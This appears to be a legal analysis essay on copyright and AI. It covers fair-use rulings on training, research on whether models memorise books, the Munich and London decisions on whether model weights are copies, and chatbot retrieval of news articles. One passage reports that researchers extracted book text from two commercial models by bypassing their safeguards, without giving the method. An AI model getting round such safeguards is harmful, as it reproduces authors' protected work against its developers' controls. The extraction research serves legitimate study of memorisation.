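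In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered Anthropic's training separately from its library and held that the training was fair use. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), he called it "transformative — spectacularly so". IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes the ruling's central comparison, that Anthropic's models trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer" in order to create something different. Alsup accepted that people may have to pay to get a book, but found it unthinkable to charge them again each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

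The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude's answers copied their books. Anthropic also used software to keep infringing text from reaching users. Judge Alsup was therefore comparing the model with a person who reads books but never recites their text to others.

Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books for the library was fair use, because Anthropic had paid for each one and merely replaced paper with a file. Keeping the pirated books in the library was not fair use, and he ordered a trial on damages. This fits the analogy well, because a would-be novelist who steals books is liable for the theft but not for what she learns from them.

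US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. With roughly half a million books at stake, Anthropic faced at least $375 million in damages and in theory up to $75 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. That is about $3,000 a book, or a hundred times what it would have paid for a new hardback at $30. The settlement covered past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It also meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's reasoning about learning in that case.

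The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, complains in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that Alsup barely explained why training is transformative, apart from comparing it to a person's reading, and then let that conclusion control the other fair use factors. The first complaint has some force. The comparison may show that learning from a book is harmless, but it does little to establish when copying the book is fair, because a human reader doesn't copy it.

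### A flood of competing books

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected the comparison but still ruled for the developer, Meta. Thirteen authors, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, had sued the company for training its Llama models on their books. According to midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta first tried to license books, gave up because of logistical problems, and downloaded them from pirate libraries instead.

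Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but disagreed about the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the work's market. Alsup had dismissed the authors' fear of competing books by saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce them. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Chhabria accused Alsup of "brushing aside concerns" about the market. Publishers Weekly quotes him as saying that teaching children is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

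Under Chhabria's theory of harm, called market dilution, an author suffers when so many competing works appear that her own sells less, even if none copies hers. Legal Newsline quotes his view that no other use of copyrighted works has anything near the potential "to flood the market with competing works". He expected the effect to vary. Machine-written mysteries might take few sales from Agatha Christie, since her readers want Christie, but they could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

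Chhabria counts lawful competition against a developer because fair use is an excuse for copying, and the fourth factor concerns the effects of that copying. A rival who studies a novel without copying it needs no excuse, but Meta had copied whole books.

Meta won because the authors had hardly argued this point. They relied instead on Llama's ability to reproduce snippets of their books and on the licence fees they could have charged for training. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* quotes Chhabria calling both arguments "clear losers". Llama could not produce enough of their text to matter, according to Heather Meeker's *Meta Wins Partial Summary Judgment in AI Infringement Claim* (2025), and the authors were not entitled to the market for training licences. Counting the lost fees as harm would be circular, since any copier who doesn't pay has by definition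 deprived the owner of a fee.

Chauvet and Lam (2025) explain in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* that the plaintiffs had to win decisively on the fourth factor because the use was highly transformative. Chhabria wrote that they had "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted by the copyright lawyer Barry Sookman, 2025). The ruling bound only the thirteen authors who sued, and he stressed that it did not make Meta's practice lawful in general. He also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay would harm the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

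The Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory six weeks earlier, in a report on generative AI training released in May 2025 as a pre-publication version. It reasoned that the fourth factor covers any effect on the market for a work, but admitted that this was new ground. It concluded, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, that some training may be fair use and some may not. The Office considered non-commercial research that does not reproduce works in its output likely to be fair, and copying from pirate sites to generate competing content unlikely to be, at least where developers could reasonably have bought licences. Judges may consider the report but do not have to follow it.

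Critics of dilution worry about where it leads. Mass Law Blog suggests that such broad dangers may call for legislation rather than case-by-case rulings on fair use, perhaps through a collective or compulsory licence like the one Congress created for piano rolls.

In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They told him that judges had already issued differing rulings on a novel question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

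### The first appeal ruling

A federal appeals court first ruled on AI training in September 2026, in a case about a much simpler machine. ROSS Intelligence sold a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters, which runs the rival service Westlaw, owns the headnotes its editors write, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion.

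*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS trained its program. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, which they graded from great to irrelevant. They used Westlaw headnotes for thousands of the questions, and the copying was beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243 of those. The program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions, and ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes.

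In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use to a jury, but in 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The law firm Klehr Harrison notes that he also recognised a potential market for AI training licences. Chhabria soon afterwards refused to count the loss of such a market. The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling against ROSS, and Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

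ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only inside a training process, but the court looked at the finished product, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also said that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that ROSS didn't need to take any, since it could have written its questions from the free opinions. Using the headnotes was easier, but "ease is not a justification for copying".

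This is a serious setback for the theory of non-expressive use. In April 2026 the same court, the Third Circuit, held that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards that lawmakers had written into the codes, even though it showed them to the public word for word. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that the standards' owner had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. The company that showed people the copied text was probably protected, while the one that kept it inside a training process lost, because the judges cared about what each product was for and whose customers it would take.

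The ROSS case is less clearly a setback for the learning argument because people did much of the copying. Contractors read headnotes and wrote questions that followed them too closely, which infringes whether the writer is training a program or writing a textbook. If they had understood the law from the headnotes and framed the questions in their own words, Thomson Reuters would have had a much weaker case.

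Authors Alliance, which had praised the HathiTrust ruling, criticized this one in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), whose full title includes the charge that the court got merger wrong. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, which is plausibly true of a one-line summary of a legal rule. The Copyright Alliance was delighted by the decision and published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) nine days later.

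How worried AI developers should be depends on the product. The court stressed that ROSS's program generated no new text, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Still, lawyers expect claimants to test the court's reasoning in the generative cases almost immediately. A company that trains on songs to sell songs looks much like ROSS. A general chatbot that helps people write emails, fix code and plan holidays is harder to describe as a replacement for any particular novel.

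### Testing the comparison

The most obvious difference is that a machine makes copies in order to learn and a person usually doesn't. People can learn for free by reading, but they often have to pay when they copy. In 1994 a federal appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco because one of its scientists had photocopied eight journal articles to keep for his research. The Copyright Office similarly wrote in its 2025 report that a student may not copy every book in the library to get an education.

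This difference may not matter to copyright's purpose. Texaco's photocopies replaced subscriptions and licences because a scientist was going to read them, but nobody reads the training copies. If a developer has bought the books, as Anthropic did with its scanned ones, the extra copies deprive authors of at most a training fee. The copying gives a court a reason to get involved, even though the copying itself is not what harms authors.

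Payment for the copy matters more, and here the analogy counts against developers. Human readers usually learn from books that someone paid for, whether the reader, a friend or a library, or that the author chose to give away. Authors live partly on those sales. A developer who claims a reader's freedom should at least get books lawfully, as readers do. Alsup took that view of the pirated library, while Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they served. Alsup's approach fits the comparison better, but it doesn't give authors much, because a developer need buy only one copy of each book, and one sale won't compensate a novelist whose readers have switched to a machine.

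Retention also sets models apart. The Copyright Office observed that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories, while training starts from perfect copies. Alsup answered that people memorise books too. Copyright has never forbidden memorising a poem, though it restricts writing the poem down or performing it in public. But a person's memory stays with them and is lost when they die, while a company can copy a model's weights to thousands of servers and sell access to them. If passages can be recovered from the weights, the comparison with memory fails, and a book is a more natural comparison. How often passages can be recovered is a question of evidence.

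Speed matters only because it makes scale possible. A novelist who writes a book in three weeks has no greater obligation to the writers who influenced her than one who takes ten years, and copyright does not penalize fast reading.

Scale has two sides, which people often confuse. One is how much material goes into the model. Somebody who reads a book a week for sixty years finishes about 3,100, so Anthropic's seven million pirated files amount to more than 2,200 such lifetimes. That total has little bearing on any one author, though it makes the analogy with human reading feel absurd. A novelist is no worse off because the developer also copied six million other books, which if anything reduce her influence on the result.

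The amount a model can produce does bear on copyright's purpose. Lawmakers could leave learning unrestricted partly because learners were slow to produce competing work. A gifted student of detective fiction might write forty novels over a career, so older writers could live with the competition. A model can quickly produce novels across the whole genre for anyone who asks, at almost no cost. If that makes writing unprofitable for people who would otherwise have written, it undermines the reason for having copyright. Chhabria is right that the schoolchildren are a poor comparison on this point.

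But it doesn't follow that copyright should count the loss. The court in *Sega* did not hold it against Accolade that its games competed with Sega's. Causation is also a difficulty. If Meta had left the thirteen authors' books out of Llama's training data, the model would have been practically as good, and the authors would still have faced any flood of machine-written books. Courts can partly answer this because the fourth fair use factor has them consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, which lets them look at the effect of training on books generally.

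An illustrator can still lose commissions to an image generator whose maker bought every picture in its training set, and copyright gives her no claim because the maker copied nothing without permission. The harm comes mainly from how cheaply machines can produce work, and only partly from copying. To win on dilution, authors will have to show how much of the harm comes from copying. They could compare what models write when trained with and without books, then look for falling sales in the genres where the difference is greatest. Chhabria had neither comparison before him.

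## Do trained models contain copies of works?

The comparison between a model and a reader fails if the model keeps the text. So does the older defence of machine analysis, which relies on the assumption that a program extracts information from a work without keeping the author's expression. If somebody can recover a novel from a model's weights, the weights may themselves be a copy of it, much as a compressed file is a copy of the original document.

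If a trained model contains a copy of a novel, an exception for mining might not cover that copy. Such an exception covers the copies that the analysis requires, and it is hard to see why a finished chatbot would require a copy of a novel. Training abroad would also help a company less, because loading the finished model onto a server in Munich would mean copying the novel there. A developer who publishes an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) would be distributing the novel too. Singapore's exception forbids supplying copies to others except for verification or joint research, so the release could be unlawful there even if the training was not.

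### Measuring memorisation

Memorisation refers to what a model can reproduce, whereas extraction means actually getting the text out of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that some training data leave such a strong imprint on a model's weights that people may be able to extract that data. They regret the word "memorisation", a technical label that suggests a student preparing for an exam. A failed extraction does not prove that a model has memorised nothing, since a different prompt might have worked.

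Researchers usually measure memorisation with probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To test a passage, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, use the first 50 as the prompt, and calculate how likely the model is to continue with exactly the other 50. That likelihood is the product of 50 separate probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A common rule counts the passage as memorised if P, the probability that the model generates it, is at least 50%. For a 50-token passage, the model must give the author's actual next token an average probability of about 98.6%, or 0.5^(1/50). This average is the geometric mean, because the probabilities are multiplied together. An average of 95% gives the passage only a 7.7% chance, 90% gives it 0.5%, and 50% gives it less than one in a quadrillion. A model could not reach the 50% threshold just by learning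 a novelist's style.

The rule can miss copies, and it also counts passages that the author cannot claim, such as a Bible verse quoted in a novel. It requires fifty tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 English words, whereas eleven words could amount to a partial copy in *Infopaq*. It also ignores a passage with a 0.5% chance of being generated, though that passage will turn up about once in every 200 attempts.

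### Which books come back

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. Because the weights were public, they could read the token probabilities directly instead of generating text repeatedly. They found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorised a few books completely. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and taking the likeliest token at every step, the researchers reproduced almost the entire novel word for word.

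The amount of memorized text varies widely between models and between books. In the study's first release, 42% of the passages in *Harry Potter* passed the 50% test on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4.4% on Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of similar size. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, 0.13% passed on Llama 3.1 70B. The whole of *Harry Potter* could be extracted even though fewer than half its passages passed, because the correct token only has to rank first at each step, which it can do with a probability well below 98.6%.

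Kadrey is the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and the low figure for his book fits the evidence in that case. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes Judge Chhabria's finding that an expert who tried hard to make Llama reproduce the plaintiffs' books never got it to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks. J. K. Rowling would have had far better evidence against Meta. An author who claims that a model contains her book has to test that book on that model, so it is difficult to decide the question for thousands of authors at once.

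Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their makers keep the weights secret and add safeguards against copying. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers gave four models the opening of a book, asked for the rest and compared the answers with the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers recovered some books almost whole from Claude, 95.8% in one case, but only about 4% from GPT-4.1.

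These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose whichever settings yielded the most text from each one. Extraction failed for some books. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. There are also easier ways to read *Harry Potter* for free. But the experiments are strong evidence that a model can store a book, because it couldn't recite most of a novel from its opening words unless its weights held the novel in some form.

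### Lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Two courts ruled on the question within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the German music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and do not store specific training data, and that the rules on mining dealt with any copyright problem.

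The Munich Regional Court largely agreed with GEMA. Simple requests had produced the lyrics, which were too long and distinctive for a coincidence, so the judges inferred that the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained them. It did not matter that nobody can read lyrics in a list of numbers, because the EU's reproduction right covers copies "in any form". gunnercooke's *AI in the sights* explains that the court accepted the German version of Article 4 for copies that prepare an analysis, but not for permanent copies in the model that interfere with authors' exploitation rights. The court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

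Some commentators took the judgment to mean that the exception never covers AI training. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues instead that the judgment confirms developers may rely on the exception as long as their training does not lead to memorisation. That is the better reading, though it leaves developers to find out which works their models have memorised.

Getty Images had dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion, but the High Court in London still had to decide whether the model's maker, Stability AI, had dealt in an "infringing copy" by offering it in the UK. Under the 1988 Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this test because Stability had copied its photographs to make the weights. It did not argue that the weights contained the photographs.

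Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, like a set of weights. But in her view an infringing copy has to be a copy, so it must have contained the work at some point, and Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* compares her ruling with the German one and predicts that international consensus will take years.

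In November 2026, Getty asked the Court of Appeal to hold Stability liable, Pinsent Masons reported. The argument is mainly about how to read the statute, so Getty could win without showing that the model memorised any works. If it won, any model whose developer copied works abroad without a licence could be an infringing copy once it enters the UK, even if nobody could extract a picture from it. British law would then be stricter than the Munich ruling, and training overseas would no longer protect a company that sells to British customers.

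### Six songs and 176 attempts

The Munich court ruled on the subject again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's claim against the song-generator company Suno. According to Conventus Law, GEMA prompted Suno's program with the lyrics, title and a style tag for six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but gave no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and some of the resulting tracks had the original tunes.

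Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. The judges replied that GEMA's complaint concerned six songs, and that models tend to retain the works that occur most often in their training data. The reply is sound, since 1% of a million recordings is 10,000, and a model could stay below that limit and still contain the most popular songs.

Suno also blamed GEMA's prompts for the resemblance. The court replied that lyrics determine which syllables are stressed but not the tune, so a matching tune must have come from the model. It considered the repeated attempts irrelevant because an identical prompt has the same probabilities every time. That is true, but more attempts make at least one accidental match more likely. If each attempt had a one-in-1,000 chance of an accidental match, 176 attempts would produce at least one about 16% of the time. If the chance were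 one in a million, they would almost never do so. The judges compared the songs note by note, and the chance of matching a long melody by accident is much closer to one in a million, so they were probably right. Still, they refused to hear an expert who could have estimated the odds.

In the OpenAI case, the court described the models as taking over the lyrics completely. The Suno ruling relaxed this standard, holding that weights can contain a copy of a work even if they retain only part of its content, and that what they retain matters more than how much. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still contains the song.

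The court again applied the mining exception to the training corpus but not to works memorised in the model. It reasoned that the exception assumes analysis does not affect the author's own exploitation of the work, which is no longer true once the work is contained in the weights. Suno also had a problem with lawful access, because it had bypassed a technical barrier that lets people listen to music on YouTube but not download it.

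The judges then added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This is very hard to reconcile with Advocate General Szpunar's view that the exception generally permits training. Most models have not memorised most books, but no developer can guarantee that a large model has memorised nothing. Taken literally, the judges' statement would therefore exclude nearly every large generative model from the exception. Suno can appeal the ruling.

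The court also applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected fair use, but left open whether the weights are copies under that law. Lemley and Cooper write that no American court has decided that question either, although more than a hundred AI copyright suits are pending. Some early claimants argued that a model is an adaptation of everything in its training data, but judges generally rejected that argument.

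### Could both courts be right?

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Song lyrics | Photographs | Six songs, without the lyrics |
| What the claimant said about the model | It holds the lyrics | Stability copied photographs to make it | It holds the songs |
| Evidence that the works come back out | Yes, after simple prompts | None needed for Getty's argument | Yes, after 4 to 176 attempts |
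| Is the model a copy? | Yes | No | Yes, under German law |

According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, lawyers who disagree about these cases are choosing between testing what a model can regenerate and testing what it stores. If regeneration is the test, the results are compatible, because GEMA showed that the model reproduced its lyrics and Getty built its case on something else. Under that test, someone who could make Stable Diffusion reproduce a particular photograph on request would have an argument in London that Getty never made, and GEMA would have lost in Munich if the model had never reproduced the lyrics.

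The technical facts that matter are therefore about particular works, and a judge can consider them without deciding what a neural network really is. The judge needs to know whether the model reproduces the work, how often, and whether the prompt already contained the reproduced material. It also helps to know how often a model not trained on the work would produce something as close. The number of copies in the training data can explain the results, since the lyrics of a famous song appear on many websites, while a stock photograph may appear only once among billions of images.

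Several scholars think the answer should depend on what is inside the model. Guadamuz considers it technically inaccurate to treat patterns in weights as copies. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* points out that nobody can read a song in a matrix of weights. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, examines whether something so probabilistic and imperceptible should count as reproduction. But nobody can read a song in an MP3 file either, and in 1976 American law stopped requiring copies to be human-readable.

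The better objection to calling a model a copy is that it may reproduce a work only rarely. An MP3 player plays the song every time, whereas a model may produce the work once in 176 attempts. A program that prints random letters could in theory print *Harry Potter*, and nobody would call that program a copy. The mere possibility of reproducing a work can't be enough, so courts need some threshold for how likely reproduction must be.

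Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* and almost certainly does not contain *Sandman Slim*. A song that takes 176 attempts to extract would be a difficult case. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic, and this standard would protect developers from most claims. But the standard also follows from research he helped carry out, which was inconvenient for Meta.

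The two authors call the result unsatisfying as policy. Oddly, it means that a lawful file may become an infringing copy if somebody finds a better prompt, even though nobody has changed the file. A company that offers the model for download can't know in advance how many works this will affect.

Responsibility for an infringing output also depends on the prompt. The Munich court treated Suno as the direct infringer because its model reproduced the songs in response to open-ended prompts. The court defined steering prompts as suggestive ones that push the model towards a particular result. Conventus Law notes that the court's reasoning would not cover a provider whose model infringes only after steering. A request to continue *Harry Potter* from its opening lines looks much more like steering than a request for a song in a given style. The book experiments may therefore be better evidence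 of what the weights contain than of a company's liability for what its customers receive.

The EU's Court of Justice could choose between the tests in *Like Company v Google*, but the case is poorly suited to settling the question. Szpunar discusses the trained model only in the provisional part of his opinion, and the publisher, which could not show that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, cannot show that the weights contain them.

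### Removing duplicates and blocking outputs

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. This works least well for famous works. Software easily finds identical files, but a hit song also exists in covers, live recordings and karaoke versions, and passages from a famous novel appear in quotations, study guides and fan pages. The owners of famous works are also the most likely to sue. Removing duplicates reduces the number of infringements, but any work the model still memorises can infringe, because the Munich court considers each work separately.

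A developer can also check each answer against known texts and withhold it if it matches. Anthropic did, and this helped the company in *Bartz*, where Judge Alsup remarked that the authors would have had a different case if users had seen infringing outputs. The Munich court relied on that remark when it rejected Suno's fair use defence, because Suno's users could receive the songs.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, filtering outputs does not prevent infringement, because the infringing copy exists as soon as the weights hold the work, whether or not anybody asks for it. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that text can remain in the weights despite safeguards. In practice, a good filter might still protect a developer, because a claimant like GEMA proves memorisation by collecting outputs. It offers no such protection for an open-weight model, which people can run without the filter.

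A filter deals with the harm to authors if nobody ever receives their text. HathiTrust won although it kept complete copies of books, because its search tool showed the public none of their text. An American judge could likewise accept that a chatbot's weights contain copies and still excuse them as fair use. European judges have no equivalent of fair use, so if the weights contain a copy, the developer needs a licence or a specific exception. The Munich court has ruled that the mining exception does not apply, however good the filter.

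## Who is reading when a chatbot or agent fetches a page?

A chatbot can repeat an article it never memorised by looking it up while the user waits. The wording then comes from the web page rather than the model's weights, so removing duplicates from the training data does not prevent the copying. A program reads the page, and a few seconds later a person reads the text the program produces from it. The law therefore has to separate machine reading from human reading at some point between the user's question and the chatbot's answer.

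### From the question to the answer

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether the local lido is closing. Products differ in the details, but most systems do roughly the following:

1. The system decides whether it needs outside information and turns the question into search queries.
2. It runs the queries against a search index, a store of web pages that a crawler has copied in advance.
3. It takes the text of promising pages from the index, or downloads them afresh from the websites.
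4. It splits the pages into passages and picks the few that best match the question.
5. It puts those passages into the prompt, the text the model works from, next to the user's question.
6. The model writes an answer one token at a time, usually with links to the pages.

The company makes copies, starting with the search index. The index may keep a page for months, while the passages in the prompt may last only until the model finishes its answer. No person sees any of the author's expression until the answer appears on screen.

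A model can reproduce an article much more easily when the article is in its prompt than when it was one of billions of texts in its training data. A model that fetches pages can also quote a story that a newspaper published an hour ago. Whether it quotes, paraphrases or picks out one fact depends on the user's request, the company's instructions to the model, and chance.

Whether retrieval resembles mining depends on which step is considered. The download resembles mining, because a program copies pages and extracts information from them, but the answer resembles the press summaries that Infopaq sold.

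### A pool that did not exist

In *Like Company v Google*, the user who asked Gemini about Kozsó's dolphins named the website and requested a summary of that particular article. Rijo recounts that Gemini described a pool on the Tihany peninsula measuring 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. It also mentioned critics who doubted that dolphins could settle there and worried that the building work would damage the environment. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size could hold 1,875 cubic metres.

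Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* attributes Gemini's answer to retrieval through Google's search index, not to training. The case file is unclear on this point. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court describes Gemini as neither a database nor an information retrieval system, but also says it collects data through Google Search. At the hearing, according to the Courthouse News reporter Eunseo Hong, Google's lawyer told the judges that the model "constructs text probabilistically" and does not retrieve stored passages. That describes how Gemini chooses its words, but not where it got its information about the article, which could have come from a page fetched moments earlier.

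Like Company argued that the answer showed the chatbot had accessed its article. It had agreed to let search engines display its pages, but argued that this did not permit a chatbot to retell them. Google replied that the answer reached no new public, since anybody could already open the free article. It also argued that Gemini had repeated only some of the article's facts and made up most of the rest, and that the exceptions for temporary copies and TDM would cover any copying.

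The press publishers' right in Article 15 does not cover linking to articles or using "individual words or very short extracts". It also does not cover private or non-commercial uses by individual users, which matters if a chatbot counts as the user's own tool.

### Two ways to infringe

Szpunar concluded that retrieval, unlike training, is an online use of a press publication, so Article 15 applies to it. The system may also make technical copies of articles along the way. Whether those copies matter legally depends on two questions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union sets out in its press release:

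- Did the chatbot reach the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall or a technical block on scraping?
- Does the answer reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original?

The press release describes these as two factors, which could suggest that a publisher has to prove both. Schrepel and KIberblick read the opinion as making either one sufficient. Their reading fits Szpunar's reasoning better, because a chatbot that breaks through a paywall has already taken something the publisher was selling, whatever it then tells the user.

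To see how the test works, imagine a local paper's article on the lido begins: "For ninety summers our children learned to be brave here. On Tuesday the council voted, nine to four, to bury the place in concrete." The article continues like this for a page, and anyone can read it for free.

A chatbot that answers "The council voted 9–4 on Tuesday to close the lido" does not infringe copyright, because it has passed on only a bare fact. A neighbour who had read the newspaper could say the same thing.

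Now suppose the chatbot retells the whole article in order, beginning: "Generations of local children found their courage at the lido over ninety summers, but councillors have now chosen to entomb it." Hardly any words match, but the images and their sequence are the journalist's. If the whole answer is like this, it probably infringes, because it gives the reader nearly everything in the article. A single such sentence would be a weaker case for infringement, since the reader would still have to open the article for the rest.

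In the third version, the newspaper reserves the article for subscribers, and the chatbot's fetching program gets past the paywall. The answer gives the vote, the repair bill and the closing date without reusing any of the newspaper's expression, but the copies made in fetching the article infringe copyright. If the chatbot had found the same three facts in the council's published minutes, it could have given the same answer lawfully.

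The lawful and unlawful answers are identical, so the user can't tell them apart. Szpunar's test therefore depends on how the article entered the system and what came out, and what the machine does in between is largely unrestricted. This is a sensible way to divide machine reading from human reading, but it protects publishers less than the phrase about no longer needing the original suggests. Somebody who only wanted to know whether the lido was closing has no reason to open the article once the chatbot has told them. The publisher loses that visit and has no claim, because the right applies only when an answer contains recognisable expression from the article and also substitutes for it.

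Lawyers disagree about whether paraphrasing keeps a chatbot's answer outside Article 15, the publishers' right. Bonadio, whose article lists funding from Google, argues that retrieval-based summaries fall outside it if they paraphrase and stay within "very short extracts". According to Rijo, Szpunar thinks that paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful. Szpunar's position is more workable, because a language model can reword any text instantly, so chatbots could always avoid the publishers' right if rewording were enough.

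### Making available, and who answers for it

An answer that copies an article's expression may be a reproduction even if only one person receives it. Making the article available to the public requires more. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would generally find this where the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers to questions about it. One such answer among hundreds would probably not be enough.

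Google's argument about a new public comes from the EU Court's case law on links. In *Svensson* (2014), the Court held that linking to a freely accessible article does not communicate it to a new public. In *Renckhoff* (2018), however, it held that a school needed permission to repost on its own website a photograph that was already free to view elsewhere, partly because the photographer would otherwise lose control over it. An answer that retells an article is closer to the reposted photograph, because users who have received the answer still have it after the newspaper takes the article down, when a link would stop working.

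The provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken adequate measures against them. These measures must be credible and effective. KIberblick notes that the opinion does not specify which measures are adequate, and suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of borrowed passages, and automatic comparison with the original. Szpunar observed that Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place.

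He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open implicitly allow chatbots to use them. Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a publisher's site appears in search results. Leaving articles open is therefore poor evidence that a publisher consents to chatbots using them.

Schrepel thinks this observation undermines another part of the opinion. Szpunar wrote that his interpretation gives publishers a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need the press to answer questions about the news. Schrepel objects that a publisher that refuses access risks losing its search visitors, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. His objection is convincing for a small site like Like Company's, which depends on advertising and covers news that others can report, but less convincing for a newspaper whose reporting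 nobody else has.

Szpunar thought that Gemini's answer about the dolphins did not appear to meet his test. The answer departed so far from the article that it can hardly have reused the article's expression. This result is awkward because the inaccuracy helped Google. An accurate, closely worded summary would have put the company at greater risk. A publisher whose name appears beside invented details needs a different legal claim, such as one based on trade marks or unfair competition.

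### Newspapers against answer engines

Publishers in Japan and the United States have brought both kinds of claim against Perplexity, an American company whose search engine answers questions in prose with links to its sources.

The Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, was the first in the country to sue Perplexity, filing in the Tokyo District Court in August 2025. It alleged that Perplexity had copied 119,467 of its articles between February and June of that year and asked for about 2.17 billion yen in damages. It calculated the damages at 16,500 yen per article, plus 10% for legal costs. Later that month, Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun jointly sued in the same court, asking for 2.2 billion yen each. They alleged that Perplexity had ignored their robots.txt files and had given wrong information while citing their articles as the source.

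The Japanese suits were still pending in September 2026. Under Article 30-4, much should depend on whether Perplexity aimed to relay only the facts or also the newspapers' wording. If it meant people to read the wording, it would have to rely on Article 47-5, which limits what a service may display.

In the United States, Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024. Their complaint emphasized that Perplexity invited users to "Skip the Links". Perplexity replied that the publishers wanted to own publicly reported facts. In August 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. The ruling settled only where the case would be heard. Encyclopaedia Britannica, the Chicago Tribune and The New York Times filed similar suits before the end of 2025.

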